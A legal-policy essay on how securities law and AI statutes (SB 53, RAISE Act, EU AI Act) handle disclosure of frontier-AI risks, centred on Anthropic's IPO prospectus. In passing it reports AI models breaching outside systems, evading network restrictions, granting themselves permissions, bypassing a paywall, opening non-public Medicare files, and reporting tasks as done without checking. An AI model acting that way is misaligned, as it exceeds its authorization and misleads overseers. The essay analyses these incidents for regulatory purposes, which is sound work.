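A restaurant chain misleads investors if it warns that food poisoning could hurt its sales without mentioning that hundreds of its customers fell ill last month. The warning is true, but "could" suggests that nothing has happened yet. The federal appeals court in New York said in *Rombach v. Chang* (2004) that warning about a future risk does not excuse silence about one that has already happened.

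Two later cases applied the rule to technology companies. In 2018 Google discovered that a software bug had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, had warned in its annual report that such failures could harm its business, and it stated in its next quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court in California allowed investors' suit over those quarterly reports to go ahead. Facebook, in its annual report for 2016, described misuse of its users' data by outsiders as something that could happen. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data improperly, and investors alleged that Facebook knew this. Facebook argued that the episode had not yet hurt its business when it filed the report, but the same court ruled in 2023 that the statement could still mislead investors.

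The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without a decision, so courts still disagree about how far the rule extends. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati has treated risk factors as statements about the future that tell a reader little about the past. An issuer that may face suits anywhere in the country has good reason to follow the stricter view. Both technology cases were fraud suits under Section 10(b). The rule is more dangerous to a company in a registered offering, because a buyer suing under Section 11 does not have to prove intent or recklessness.

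Anthropic's test incidents show how the rule works. In its summary of risk factors, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the company wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". The models had already behaved this way in tests by 18 November, when the registration statement took effect. If Anthropic had disclosed nothing more, a buyer would have had a strong argument that "may" was misleading.

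The prospectus describes the break-ins on page 48, according to Diario Popular. Anthropic added that its own and other companies' models had evaded network restrictions, given themselves unauthorized permissions, and reported tasks as finished without checking the results. Courts read a prospectus as a whole, so page 48 probably makes up for any shortcomings in the summary. Anthropic had already announced in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, so at most some of the details were new, although Hindustan Times calls the incidents previously undisclosed.

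The July announcement would not by itself have satisfied the Act. Buyers do not have to search a company's website for corrections, and Anthropic could hardly prove that millions of shareholders had read the announcement. Wide publicity might help Anthropic argue that an omission did not matter, because the share price would already have reflected the news.

On 25 October, just before the public filing, Anthropic disclosed another incident, in which Claude had bypassed a paywall and retrieved voter counts from the state of Georgia without human authorization. Georgia's election office said that Claude had consulted only public information. Anthropic had more than three weeks to add the incident to the registration statement before it took effect. Whether it needed to depends on whether the incident was material. Public voter counts have little value as stolen data, but some investors might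 care that a model had again gotten around a barrier without permission.

The rule also applies to warnings about safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned that someone could inadvertently disable its automated filters and monitoring systems. If an engineer had already switched off an important filter by mistake and left it off for a week, that warning would have the same defect as Facebook's. An underwriter could look for such an episode in the company's incident records.

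However, a company can comply without revealing much. SpaceX's draft uses six words to say that it had lost access to markets before, without identifying the countries or the reasons. The rule prevents an issuer from presenting a past event as a mere possibility, but it requires further detail only where omitting it would mislead investors about something material.

### Whether long lists of risks inform anyone

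Reuters, in CNA's report on SpaceX, notes that risk disclosures alert investors to potential problems and help protect the company from later lawsuits. Companies therefore have two reasons to write long risk sections, and because the same sentence can serve both, it is hard to judge a section's purpose from its length.

Anthropic's filing gives some support to the view that such sections inform investors. In it, the company disclosed that it had delayed the initial training of a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. It also disclosed that its tools for tracking its models' progress rely on indicators that can arrive late, so it might notice a major acceleration only after it had happened. A competitor could use these specific admissions against Anthropic, and the company is unlikely to have volunteered them in an advertisement.

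The risk factors section also changed while the SEC was reviewing the filing. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) describes a September draft with about 80 pages of risk factors in a main body of 261 pages. The public version had 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, so their share fell slightly, from about 31 to 28 percent, even though the section grew. SEC staff may have prompted some of the added pages, but new incidents and the company's own lawyers could equally explain them.

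The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) compares successive drafts to infer what the SEC staff might have asked, and acknowledges that not every change answers an SEC comment. Its clearest finding is that a table of contractual obligations was blank in every confidential draft and the October filing, then showed $895.4 billion in the November amendment. The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect to publish its comment letters, so Anthropic's will appear in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. They should show whether the staff pressed Anthropic on safety or only on accounting.

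Other features of the filing fit the view that long lists of risks mainly protect the issuer. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long list of risks. Investors rarely sue over a warning that proved too gloomy, but a missing warning can cost billions, so a cautious lawyer will add almost any risk that comes to mind. When every company does this, investors learn little about a particular company from the presence of a warning.

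A long filing can still understate risk. The blogger thezvi, who read Anthropic's filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company plays down the danger considerably. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of controlling its models mostly as an ordinary business matter. He considers most of any S-1 repetitive boilerplate, but says the important parts still need attention.

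The protective view seems more accurate for general warnings, and the informative view for reports of events. Anthropic's sentence about catastrophic risks to humanity would be just as true in any other frontier developer's prospectus. But only Anthropic could report that its models spent up to 34 hours in sessions where they were connected to the internet by mistake. A regulator that wanted informative disclosure would do better to ask for incidents, test results and delays than for a longer list of possible risks.

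### What would happen if a safety evaluator signed

Under the Act, an outside safety evaluator could accept the same responsibility for statements about the models that a named auditor has for the accounts. Press reports on the prospectus mention no evaluator that did so, and the one outside tester they do mention made the mistake that left the models online.

Suppose Anthropic had written in the prospectus that a named testing firm had examined its latest model and found that the safeguards would stop a novice from using the model to make a biological weapon. If the firm had consented to be named as an expert and the passage was false, existing law would have let anyone who bought the registered shares sue the firm, even without a contract with it. The firm would then have needed to prove due diligence.

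Nobody seems to have tested whether a court would accept such a firm as an expert. An experienced model evaluator is much like an engineer, whom the Act names as an expert. But model evaluation has no licence, and no settled standards like those the judge in BarChris used to assess the auditor's work.

Mining is a closer precedent than accounting because investors cannot see how much copper is in the ground, just as they cannot see what a model can do. The SEC requires mining companies to base their published reserve estimates on the work of a qualified geologist or engineer. That person normally consents to the use of the findings in a registration statement and becomes liable for them as an expert. No comparable rule requires an AI developer to have anyone examine its models before it sells shares.

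Without such a rule, a developer can easily keep its evaluators out of the prospectus. SEC staff guidance lets a company use an outside report in preparing its filing without naming the author, provided that it presents the conclusions as its own. The company is then liable for those conclusions, but the evaluator is not liable under Section 11. This applies even to evaluators with unusually good access, such as those Anthropic has promised, according to thezvi, to let work inside the company. They will be liable to its shareholders under Section 11 only if they agree to be named.

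Few evaluators would agree to be named as experts on present terms. Suppose the passage about biological weapons turned out to be false and the news cut $5 from each share's value. If every buyer still held her shares and could trace them, the claim on 1.127 billion shares would come to about $5.6 billion. The law caps what underwriters owe, but not what experts owe. A small testing firm would have received a modest fee for its consent and would go bankrupt long before it had paid the claim. It might agree to certify something much narrower, such as a model's scores on particular tests in a particular week. That would be easier to defend but would tell investors less about whether the model is safe.

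Naming an evaluator also has a drawback that its supporters could overlook. Because underwriters are allowed to rely on a passage that an expert has certified, twenty-two banks could look less closely at the statements that worry the public most. That division of labour is sensible if the evaluator is competent and independent, but if it is neither, investors would have been better off if the banks had questioned the statements themselves.

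### How much money reaches whom

Under Section 11, Anthropic's buyers could recover at most the total offering price, about $93.5 billion (1.127 billion shares × $83). They would recover that much only if the shares became worthless, the false statement had caused the entire fall, and every buyer could trace her shares to the offering.

Tracing shares will become difficult as unregistered ones reach the market. Anthropic set out about 23 possible dates or events at which existing shareholders may sell some of their shares, according to the National Law Review. IBTimes Australia reports that the shares Google, Nvidia and other investors bought privately will generally convert into ordinary shares when those investors sell them to unaffiliated buyers.

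In a smaller hypothetical disaster, Anthropic's staff know of a flaw that lets criminals take over its models, but the prospectus denies that any such flaw exists. Criminals later use it to shut down hospitals, causing $50 billion of damage. The share price falls to $60 when the denial is revealed to be false. Buyers who paid $83 could claim $23 a share under Section 11, or up to $25.9 billion in total, but the hospitals and their patients could claim nothing under that section. If the share price stayed above $83, the buyers would have no damages either, so nobody could recover under Section 11 for the false statement.

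The victims could still sue Anthropic for negligence. If the company went bankrupt, American bankruptcy law would rank their claims, like those of other ordinary creditors, ahead of shareholders' claims over a false prospectus. But they could not collect from the 22 underwriting banks, because Section 11 makes the banks liable along with the developer only to people who bought shares. The victims could not count on insurance either. CBS News reports that Anthropic itself warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

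The limit on investors' losses also affects what a company has to disclose. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude. Take a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would bankrupt Anthropic. For someone who bought at $83, the expected loss is

0.001 × $83 = $0.083,

or about 8 cents a share. A reasonable investor might well ignore it. Her figure is the same whether the accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people or $10 trillion, while the expected damage to them rises from $1 billion to $10 billion. In the extreme case the investor has even less reason to care. As thezvi observes, if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will perform identically.

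Listing also does not create a general duty to report harm to others as it happens. Anthropic must now file annual and quarterly reports, and the hypothetical-risk rule still applies to them, but investors who sue over them will usually have to prove fraud. The SEC requires public companies to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but its definition covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. The rule would not require a report if one of Anthropic's models broke into a hospital's computers and left Anthropic's own systems unharmed.

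No investor appears to have sued over the prospectus in the first days of trading. Such suits usually follow a sharp fall in the share price, so their absence is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety statements are true. The prospectus will also soon be out of date. Courts applying Section 11 assess it as of 18 November 2026, and a model that Anthropic trains the following spring will have dangers that nobody could have described in the prospectus.

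Section 11 doesn't apply to companies that don't sell registered securities. Google and Facebook, now Meta, first sold shares to the public in 2004 and 2012, and the deadline for suing over those offerings passed long ago, although any bonds they register today create new liability. According to AllMind, OpenAI had submitted its own confidential draft registration statement by June 2026, but it was still private when Anthropic listed. Investors who buy OpenAI's shares privately can sue it for fraud. The SEC's staff can read what OpenAI wrote in the draft about the risks of its models, but if the company decides not to go public, it never has to publish the draft.

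## Deciding who must register and what they must disclose

The Securities Act requires disclosure when a company offers securities. A legislature that wants safety disclosures from every frontier developer cannot rely on that trigger, because a company such as OpenAI can stay private for years. It could instead attach the duty to a model or to the company that builds models.

A securities offering is a convenient trigger because it happens on a known date and the shares stay the same afterwards. But a developer may alter a model every week, connect it to new tools, or use it internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

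### Triggers based on computing power

Most statutes identify frontier models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

Engineers can estimate the figure before training starts with a rule of thumb:

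*operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 4 percent below the American line. But that covers only the first stage, after which developers refine the model with further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite industry observers who put the later stage at 10 to 20 percent of the total. Including it raises the example to between 1.07 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁶, so whether the law covers this model depends on whether later training counts. SB 53 counts it.

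Other questions about what to count are harder. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a training run that crashed, or try a technique that turns out to have no effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a legislature could decide whether each of these should count, but two states might decide differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable method.

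Computing power is also a weak proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computing power after training, when it responds to a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, add that better algorithms let small models match abilities that once required large ones. As computing gets cheaper, the threshold also covers companies far from the frontier. Guha and colleagues expect deliberate evasion too, as when Nvidia responded to American export controls by designing chips just slow enough to avoid them.

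Congress could require registration of any model with a dangerous ability, such as being able to help make a biological weapon. Guha and colleagues object that researchers have no agreed way to measure such a property, and that a developer could adjust a model to avoid qualifying for registration when tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a worse effect, which is that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one makes the law apply.

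### Registering each model

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a national registry of frontier models with two colleagues in 2023. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that they set the first threshold just above the largest model then available, GPT-4, because the government had no knowledge of models beyond that size. They did not claim that models became dangerous at that point. Developers would confidentially report a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, but would not have to meet any safety standard.

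The most original part is the enforcement mechanism, which would require businesses that buy access to a model to check that it was registered, much as an employer checks that a new employee may work in the country. Most buyers would then refuse an unregistered model without government action. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that its competitors had not tested for, officials could quickly halt commercial use by suspending registrations.

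*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a report that Hadfield co-wrote, proposes more detailed rules. Developers would register before deployment, confirm or correct their entries twice a year, and submit full reports only on the most capable model in each family. Those who failed to comply would be fined a percentage of their annual turnover.

A registry of this kind would probably fail for lack of checking. Guha and colleagues describe the American register of clinical trials, whose sponsors must report their results or face penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Almost 55 percent of the trials in one sample broke the reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone. Registration can work, since it reduced misreporting by hedge funds, but a false entry about an AI model may be impossible to detect without an audit.

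Officials might never dare to use their power to suspend a model, because hospitals and banks that had built it into their work would lose it immediately. Suspension would also do little to stop people using a model whose files they had already downloaded. And because developers must register a model only before deploying it, they could use a dangerous one internally without registering it.

### Registering the company

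Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a company's spending. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the past year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. A covered company would report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or using, and would report major decisions between those reports. Under this approach, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

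Congress already regulates banks partly as whole companies, because a failure in a bank's internal processes can quickly make a safe product risky. Regulating AI developers the same way would cover dangers that come from the developer's conduct rather than from any one model, such as a foreign government stealing a poorly guarded algorithm or an employee sabotaging the safety systems.

A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier the split would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer for cheap but dangerous models from smaller developers. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB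 53* (2025), that such models may need further legislation.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act combine the two approaches. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Revenue is a poorer measure than spending. A start-up that spends $3 billion on training and sells nothing would avoid the heavier duties under both laws, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause would cover it.

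Another option is to extend ordinary securities reporting to large private companies. Under section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must file public reports once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, people with high income or wealth). Before the JOBS Act of 2012, the threshold was 500 holders of any kind. Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, note that a fund pooling many people's money counts as one holder and that employees paid in shares do not count. If 3,000 people invest in a developer through 30 funds, they count as only 30 holders of record. Strauss and colleagues would count every investor in the funds, and would require registration once a company had raised a set amount privately, such as $1 billion.

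In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini proposes adding registration triggers based on size, such as valuation, revenue or number of employees. A company that met one would publish the same annual and quarterly reports as a listed company without having to list its shares. Because Anthropic and SpaceX have gone public, the proposal matters mostly for OpenAI. Congress would probably have to make the change, because it wrote the existing thresholds into section 12(g), though Moini presents the proposal as an adjustment that needs no new statute.

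Moini also says that this is not a safety regime. The public would probably get audited accounts and executive pay figures, but learn about dangerous models only where they threatened earnings. Registering under section 12(g) does not involve selling securities, so there would be no underwriter and Section 11 would not apply.

A company's spending seems the best trigger for continuing duties, because officials can check it against accounts and it doesn't depend on the developer's test results. A computing threshold is still useful for the narrower purpose of setting when a covered developer must report on a particular model.

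### What is material to the public

Securities law judges what is material from the view of a reasonable investor, who has one decision to make and one aim, to avoid paying too much. Members of the public share no such decision about an AI model, and a nurse, for example, cannot sell her exposure to one, whatever she reads about it.

Guha and colleagues draw on earlier research to argue that disclosure works best when its readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. They doubt that the success of securities disclosure would transfer easily to AI, because investors can switch among many shares, analysts interpret the filings for them, and shareholders with large claims sue over omissions. A public version of a disclosure should therefore be written for a particular reader. A hospital deciding how urgently to update its equipment needs to know that a new model can find flaws in medical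 devices, while an official deciding whether to intervene needs to know that a safeguard failed in testing and what the developer did about it.

The law must also decide whose losses count. An investor in Anthropic could ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ruinous accident because her expected loss is about 8 cents a share, but a public official would take seriously the same chance of a chemical plant killing 200 people. A materiality test meant to protect the public has to add up the harm to everyone, including people who will never deal with the company.

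EU law already requires this in sustainability reporting. Under a 2022 directive, large companies must assess both how environmental and social matters affect their business and how their business affects people and the environment, an approach lawyers call double materiality.

The American AI statutes use fixed amounts of harm instead. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the RAISE Act focuses on the same kind of risk. Both acts exclude a fall in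 share value from property damage, although that is the only loss Section 11 compensates.

Fixed thresholds are easier to apply than a test of what a hypothetical reader would consider important, but they produce arbitrary results near the cutoff. A flaw that could kill 40 people falls outside the definition, however likely the accident. The statutes also use the word "material" without specifying to whom. A court deciding whether a developer's statement was materially false will therefore have to judge its importance to a particular kind of reader, and an official deciding whether to act would be a better choice than an investor.

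### Disclosure through the SEC

Strauss and colleagues would keep disclosures aimed at investors and require companies to report more. Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule, which gives listed companies four business days to report a material cyber incident. Companies file these reports on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports, and must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Strauss and colleagues judge that the rule, together with enforcement, has made such reports more timely and easier to compare.

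They propose a matching item for AI incidents. A company would have to report a failure with a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or financial results, but a change to a model would not trigger a report by itself. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, a long outage, and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. In a new section of the annual report, the company would disclose who oversees AI, how it tests AI and which suppliers it relies on. SEC guidance would list warning signs for lawyers to consider, such as a rise in the rate at which users get past a model's safeguards.

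To show that present rules leave a gap, one study collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most reported commercial agreements and other business news, and they rarely mentioned safety. An AI model classed the filings that contained enough text as positive (4,952), negative (1,367) or neutral (1,121). This evidence is suggestive at best, because companies use the form largely to announce deals, and the number of positive filings doesn't show how many incidents went unreported.

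The proposal would help investors, and sometimes other people, because a developer that weakened an important safeguard would have to consider whether to report it. It would do less about harm to strangers. Although the proposed item would cover incidents outside the company's own systems, which the cyber rule leaves out, Anthropic could still conclude that its models' break-ins during tests had no meaningful effect on a company of its size.

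### The laws of California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

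The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused to.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
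| Full duties apply to | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Published | Published | Sent to the EU's AI Office; public summary where needed |
| Report on each model | Published by release | Published by release | Sent to the AI Office; public summary where needed |
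| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading | Banned | Fines for misleading information given to the Commission |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
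| Private suit for a violation | No | No | No |

The framework is a company's own account of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous and what it does if so. In California, a large developer must follow the framework it has published and can face a penalty if it does not. A cautious company that promises a lot therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. The developer must also review the framework every year and explain material changes within 30 days, which at least makes it harder to weaken its promises quietly.

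SB 53's ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in interviews and advertisements. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption resembles Section 11's due diligence defence, except that it protects the developer itself, while an issuer cannot use the Section 11 defence.

The American penalties are small. For a developer with revenue of $25 billion a year, Moini's figure for OpenAI, a $1 million fine is about 21 minutes of revenue, whereas 3 percent of turnover would be $750 million. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million and then $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Accounts of the final version differ. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives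 the $1 million and $3 million in the table, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a limit of $1 million per violation. IRMI's account is probably right, because it follows the statute's provisions closely.

New York has gone further than California in creating a supervisor. Its Department of Financial Services will have an office dedicated to the state's AI safety act, with the power to write rules, and developers will pay for the office through fees (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, a requirement that is the closest American equivalent to registering the company.

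None of the three laws lets an injured person sue a developer for violating it. In California and New York the attorney general brings the case, and in the EU the Commission imposes the fine. SB 53 does let employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting certain dangers. A victim who sues for negligence under ordinary tort law might use the developer's published framework as evidence, by showing that the developer skipped a step it had called necessary. She would still have to prove that the omission caused her injury.

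### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report the incident if each deadline had applied, depending on when in August it found out. The SEC dates are based on the assumption that OpenAI decided the incident was material on the day it found out.

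| Deadline | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August | Did the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, not yet in force |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 6 August | 5 September | Doubtful |
| SEC cyber rule, 4 business days | 6 August | 4 September | No, OpenAI was private |
| SB 53, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | In force, but probably not for this incident |

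A report on 10 September would have missed the first three deadlines no matter which day in August OpenAI learned of the incident. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of it on or after 26 August.

SB 53 was in force and covered OpenAI, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Opening files without permission does not meet the definition on its own. If the agent had also falsified its logs to hide what it had done, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that it owed no report.

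The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so it would probably not have covered the incident even if it had been in force. The EU rules cover serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, but the files and presumably the patients were Australian. The SEC's rule would not have covered files on the Australian government's computers even if OpenAI had been a listed company.

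All these deadlines start when the company discovers an incident or reaches a decision about it. Between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and no deadline limits that interval, so a developer that rarely reads its agents' logs will rarely have to report. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe New York's 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, while the sponsor's statement says that developers must report whenever they reasonably believe one has. The sponsor's version gives a company less room to postpone its conclusion. A legislature could go further and start the clock when a developer with reasonable monitoring would have noticed the incident.

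A timely report might also have gone to the wrong place, because under SB 53 it would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. That section, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it mentions no foreign government. New York's department has wider discretion and may send reports to other governmental entities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A better rule would require the developer to notify the owner of the system its model entered.

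### Whether disclosure discourages testing

Ramakrishnan warns that tort suits discourage investigation, and mandatory disclosure can do the same. Suppose a developer could test whether its model helps with nerve agents. A good result would bring the developer little benefit, but a bad one would go into a public report, alarm customers and perhaps delay the release by months.

A trigger based on spending removes part of this problem, because it covers the developer whatever its tests show. A law could remove more of it by requiring developers to list the dangers they did not test for as well as those they did, so that missing tests would be visible. SB 53 partly does this. It requires a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous abilities and publish a summary of the results for each new model, so one that had assessed nothing would have to leave an obvious gap. However, the developer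 still chooses its own tests and could fill that gap with easy ones. Preventing this would require giving an outsider a say over the tests.

### Secrecy and security

Detailed disclosure can help unintended readers. A report explaining how a safeguard failed may show criminals how to defeat it, and a full description of training methods would help competitors and foreign governments. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act to open government to citizens, but Guha and colleagues point out that companies already use it to spy on one another.

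SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Hadfield's registry would keep everything confidential.

Supporters of confidentiality tend to overlook its drawbacks. Securities disclosure works partly because analysts, journalists and competitors read the filings and notice what looks wrong. If only a small government office reads a report, few people can catch an error, and the office becomes an attractive target for spies. Food labels show that even published statements are of little use without checks. Guha and colleagues cite a 1990s finding by Congress's audit agency that the accuracy of some 500,000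 nutrition labels would depend largely on the food industry.

A sensible rule would make test results public and keep methods confidential. For example, the public could learn that a safeguard failed in 8 percent of attempts without learning which attempts succeeded. The SEC's cyber rule is a useful precedent for disclosing incidents. Under that rule, a company need not reveal technical details that would hamper its response, and the US attorney general can approve a delay for national security or public safety reasons.

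### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that made lawyers explain their fees in advertisements. The Court allowed the state to require sellers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly.

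The conflict-minerals case shows how a disclosure law can fail this test. In 2010, Congress required companies to investigate whether certain metals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups partly funded themselves through mining. Under the SEC's rule, some companies had to state in a filing and on their websites that their products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down that requirement in 2014 and confirmed its decision in 2015, both times by two votes to one. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not extend to this kind of statement, which was unrelated to advertising. It also thought the phrase made a company confess moral responsibility for a war, and that the government had not shown the confession would reduce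 the fighting.

The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to investigate their suppliers and file reports. A legislature that required AI developers to report how many outside systems a model entered, and for how long, would be asking for facts, but requiring them to label a product "not proven safe for humanity" would be much closer to the phrase the court rejected.

Statements about catastrophic risk fall in between. Hadfield notes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, believe the technology threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, considers the idea ridiculous. A developer that agrees with LeCun could argue that a law requiring it to discuss catastrophic risk forces it into a controversy. California would answer that SB 53 does not prescribe the wording. The developer may write that it considers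 the risk negligible if it believes this and has reasonable grounds.

Courts in the western states have been receptive to such arguments. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court in California held that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police hate speech and disinformation, because the reports would force them to express opinions on disputed subjects. In November 2025 the same court blocked enforcement of a California law on climate-risk reports while it considered an appeal. That law closely parallels SB 53 because it requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their own assessment of a risk.

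AI developers have begun to bring similar cases. An earlier California statute, summarized in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. In December 2025 xAI sued to block the statute, arguing that it compelled speech and took the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The White House has taken the developers' side. IAPP describes an executive order that seeks to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits. The order also directs officials to identify state laws whose disclosure requirements may violate the First Amendment.

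Requirements to report only to the government are easier to defend because they don't force anyone to speak to the public, but they can still be unconstitutional. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially disclose their major donors to the state. The state had collected the names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly used them. California could defend confidential incident reports more easily if its officials read and acted on them.

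## Choosing the gatekeeper and deciding who pays it

A legislature that wants an outsider to examine frontier developers can choose among underwriters, financial auditors, specialist AI evaluators, accredited certifiers and liability insurers. Under Kraakman's conditions, a good gatekeeper can detect the danger, can stop the developer by refusing to cooperate, and has more to lose than to gain by ignoring the danger. Timing also matters because a developer that releases a model every two months will release six between annual audits.

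### Five candidates

| Candidate | Can it detect the danger? | What does its refusal stop today? | When does the developer need it? | What can it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | Only with hired experts | A public offering | When raising capital from the public | Damages to investors; reputation |
| Financial auditor | Good at internal controls, weak on models | A listed company's audited accounts | Every year | Reputation with many clients; licence |
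| Specialist AI evaluator | Best placed, if it has access | Usually nothing | When the developer invites it | A young reputation; few assets |
| Accredited certifier | Depends on the staff it can hire | A sale, where the law requires a certificate | At each release or major change | Accreditation |
| Liability insurer | Depends on what the developer reveals | Nothing, unless insurance is compulsory | At each renewal, usually yearly | Claims up to the policy limit |

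Underwriters risk the most money, and a company going public can hardly do without them. But their power ends with the offering. The 22 banks that sold Anthropic's shares will have no say over the models it trains next year unless it returns to them for more capital. A developer with a rich parent company needs underwriters less. Google can pay for DeepMind's research out of its advertising revenue, and when it sells bonds, the buyers mainly care whether Google will repay them.

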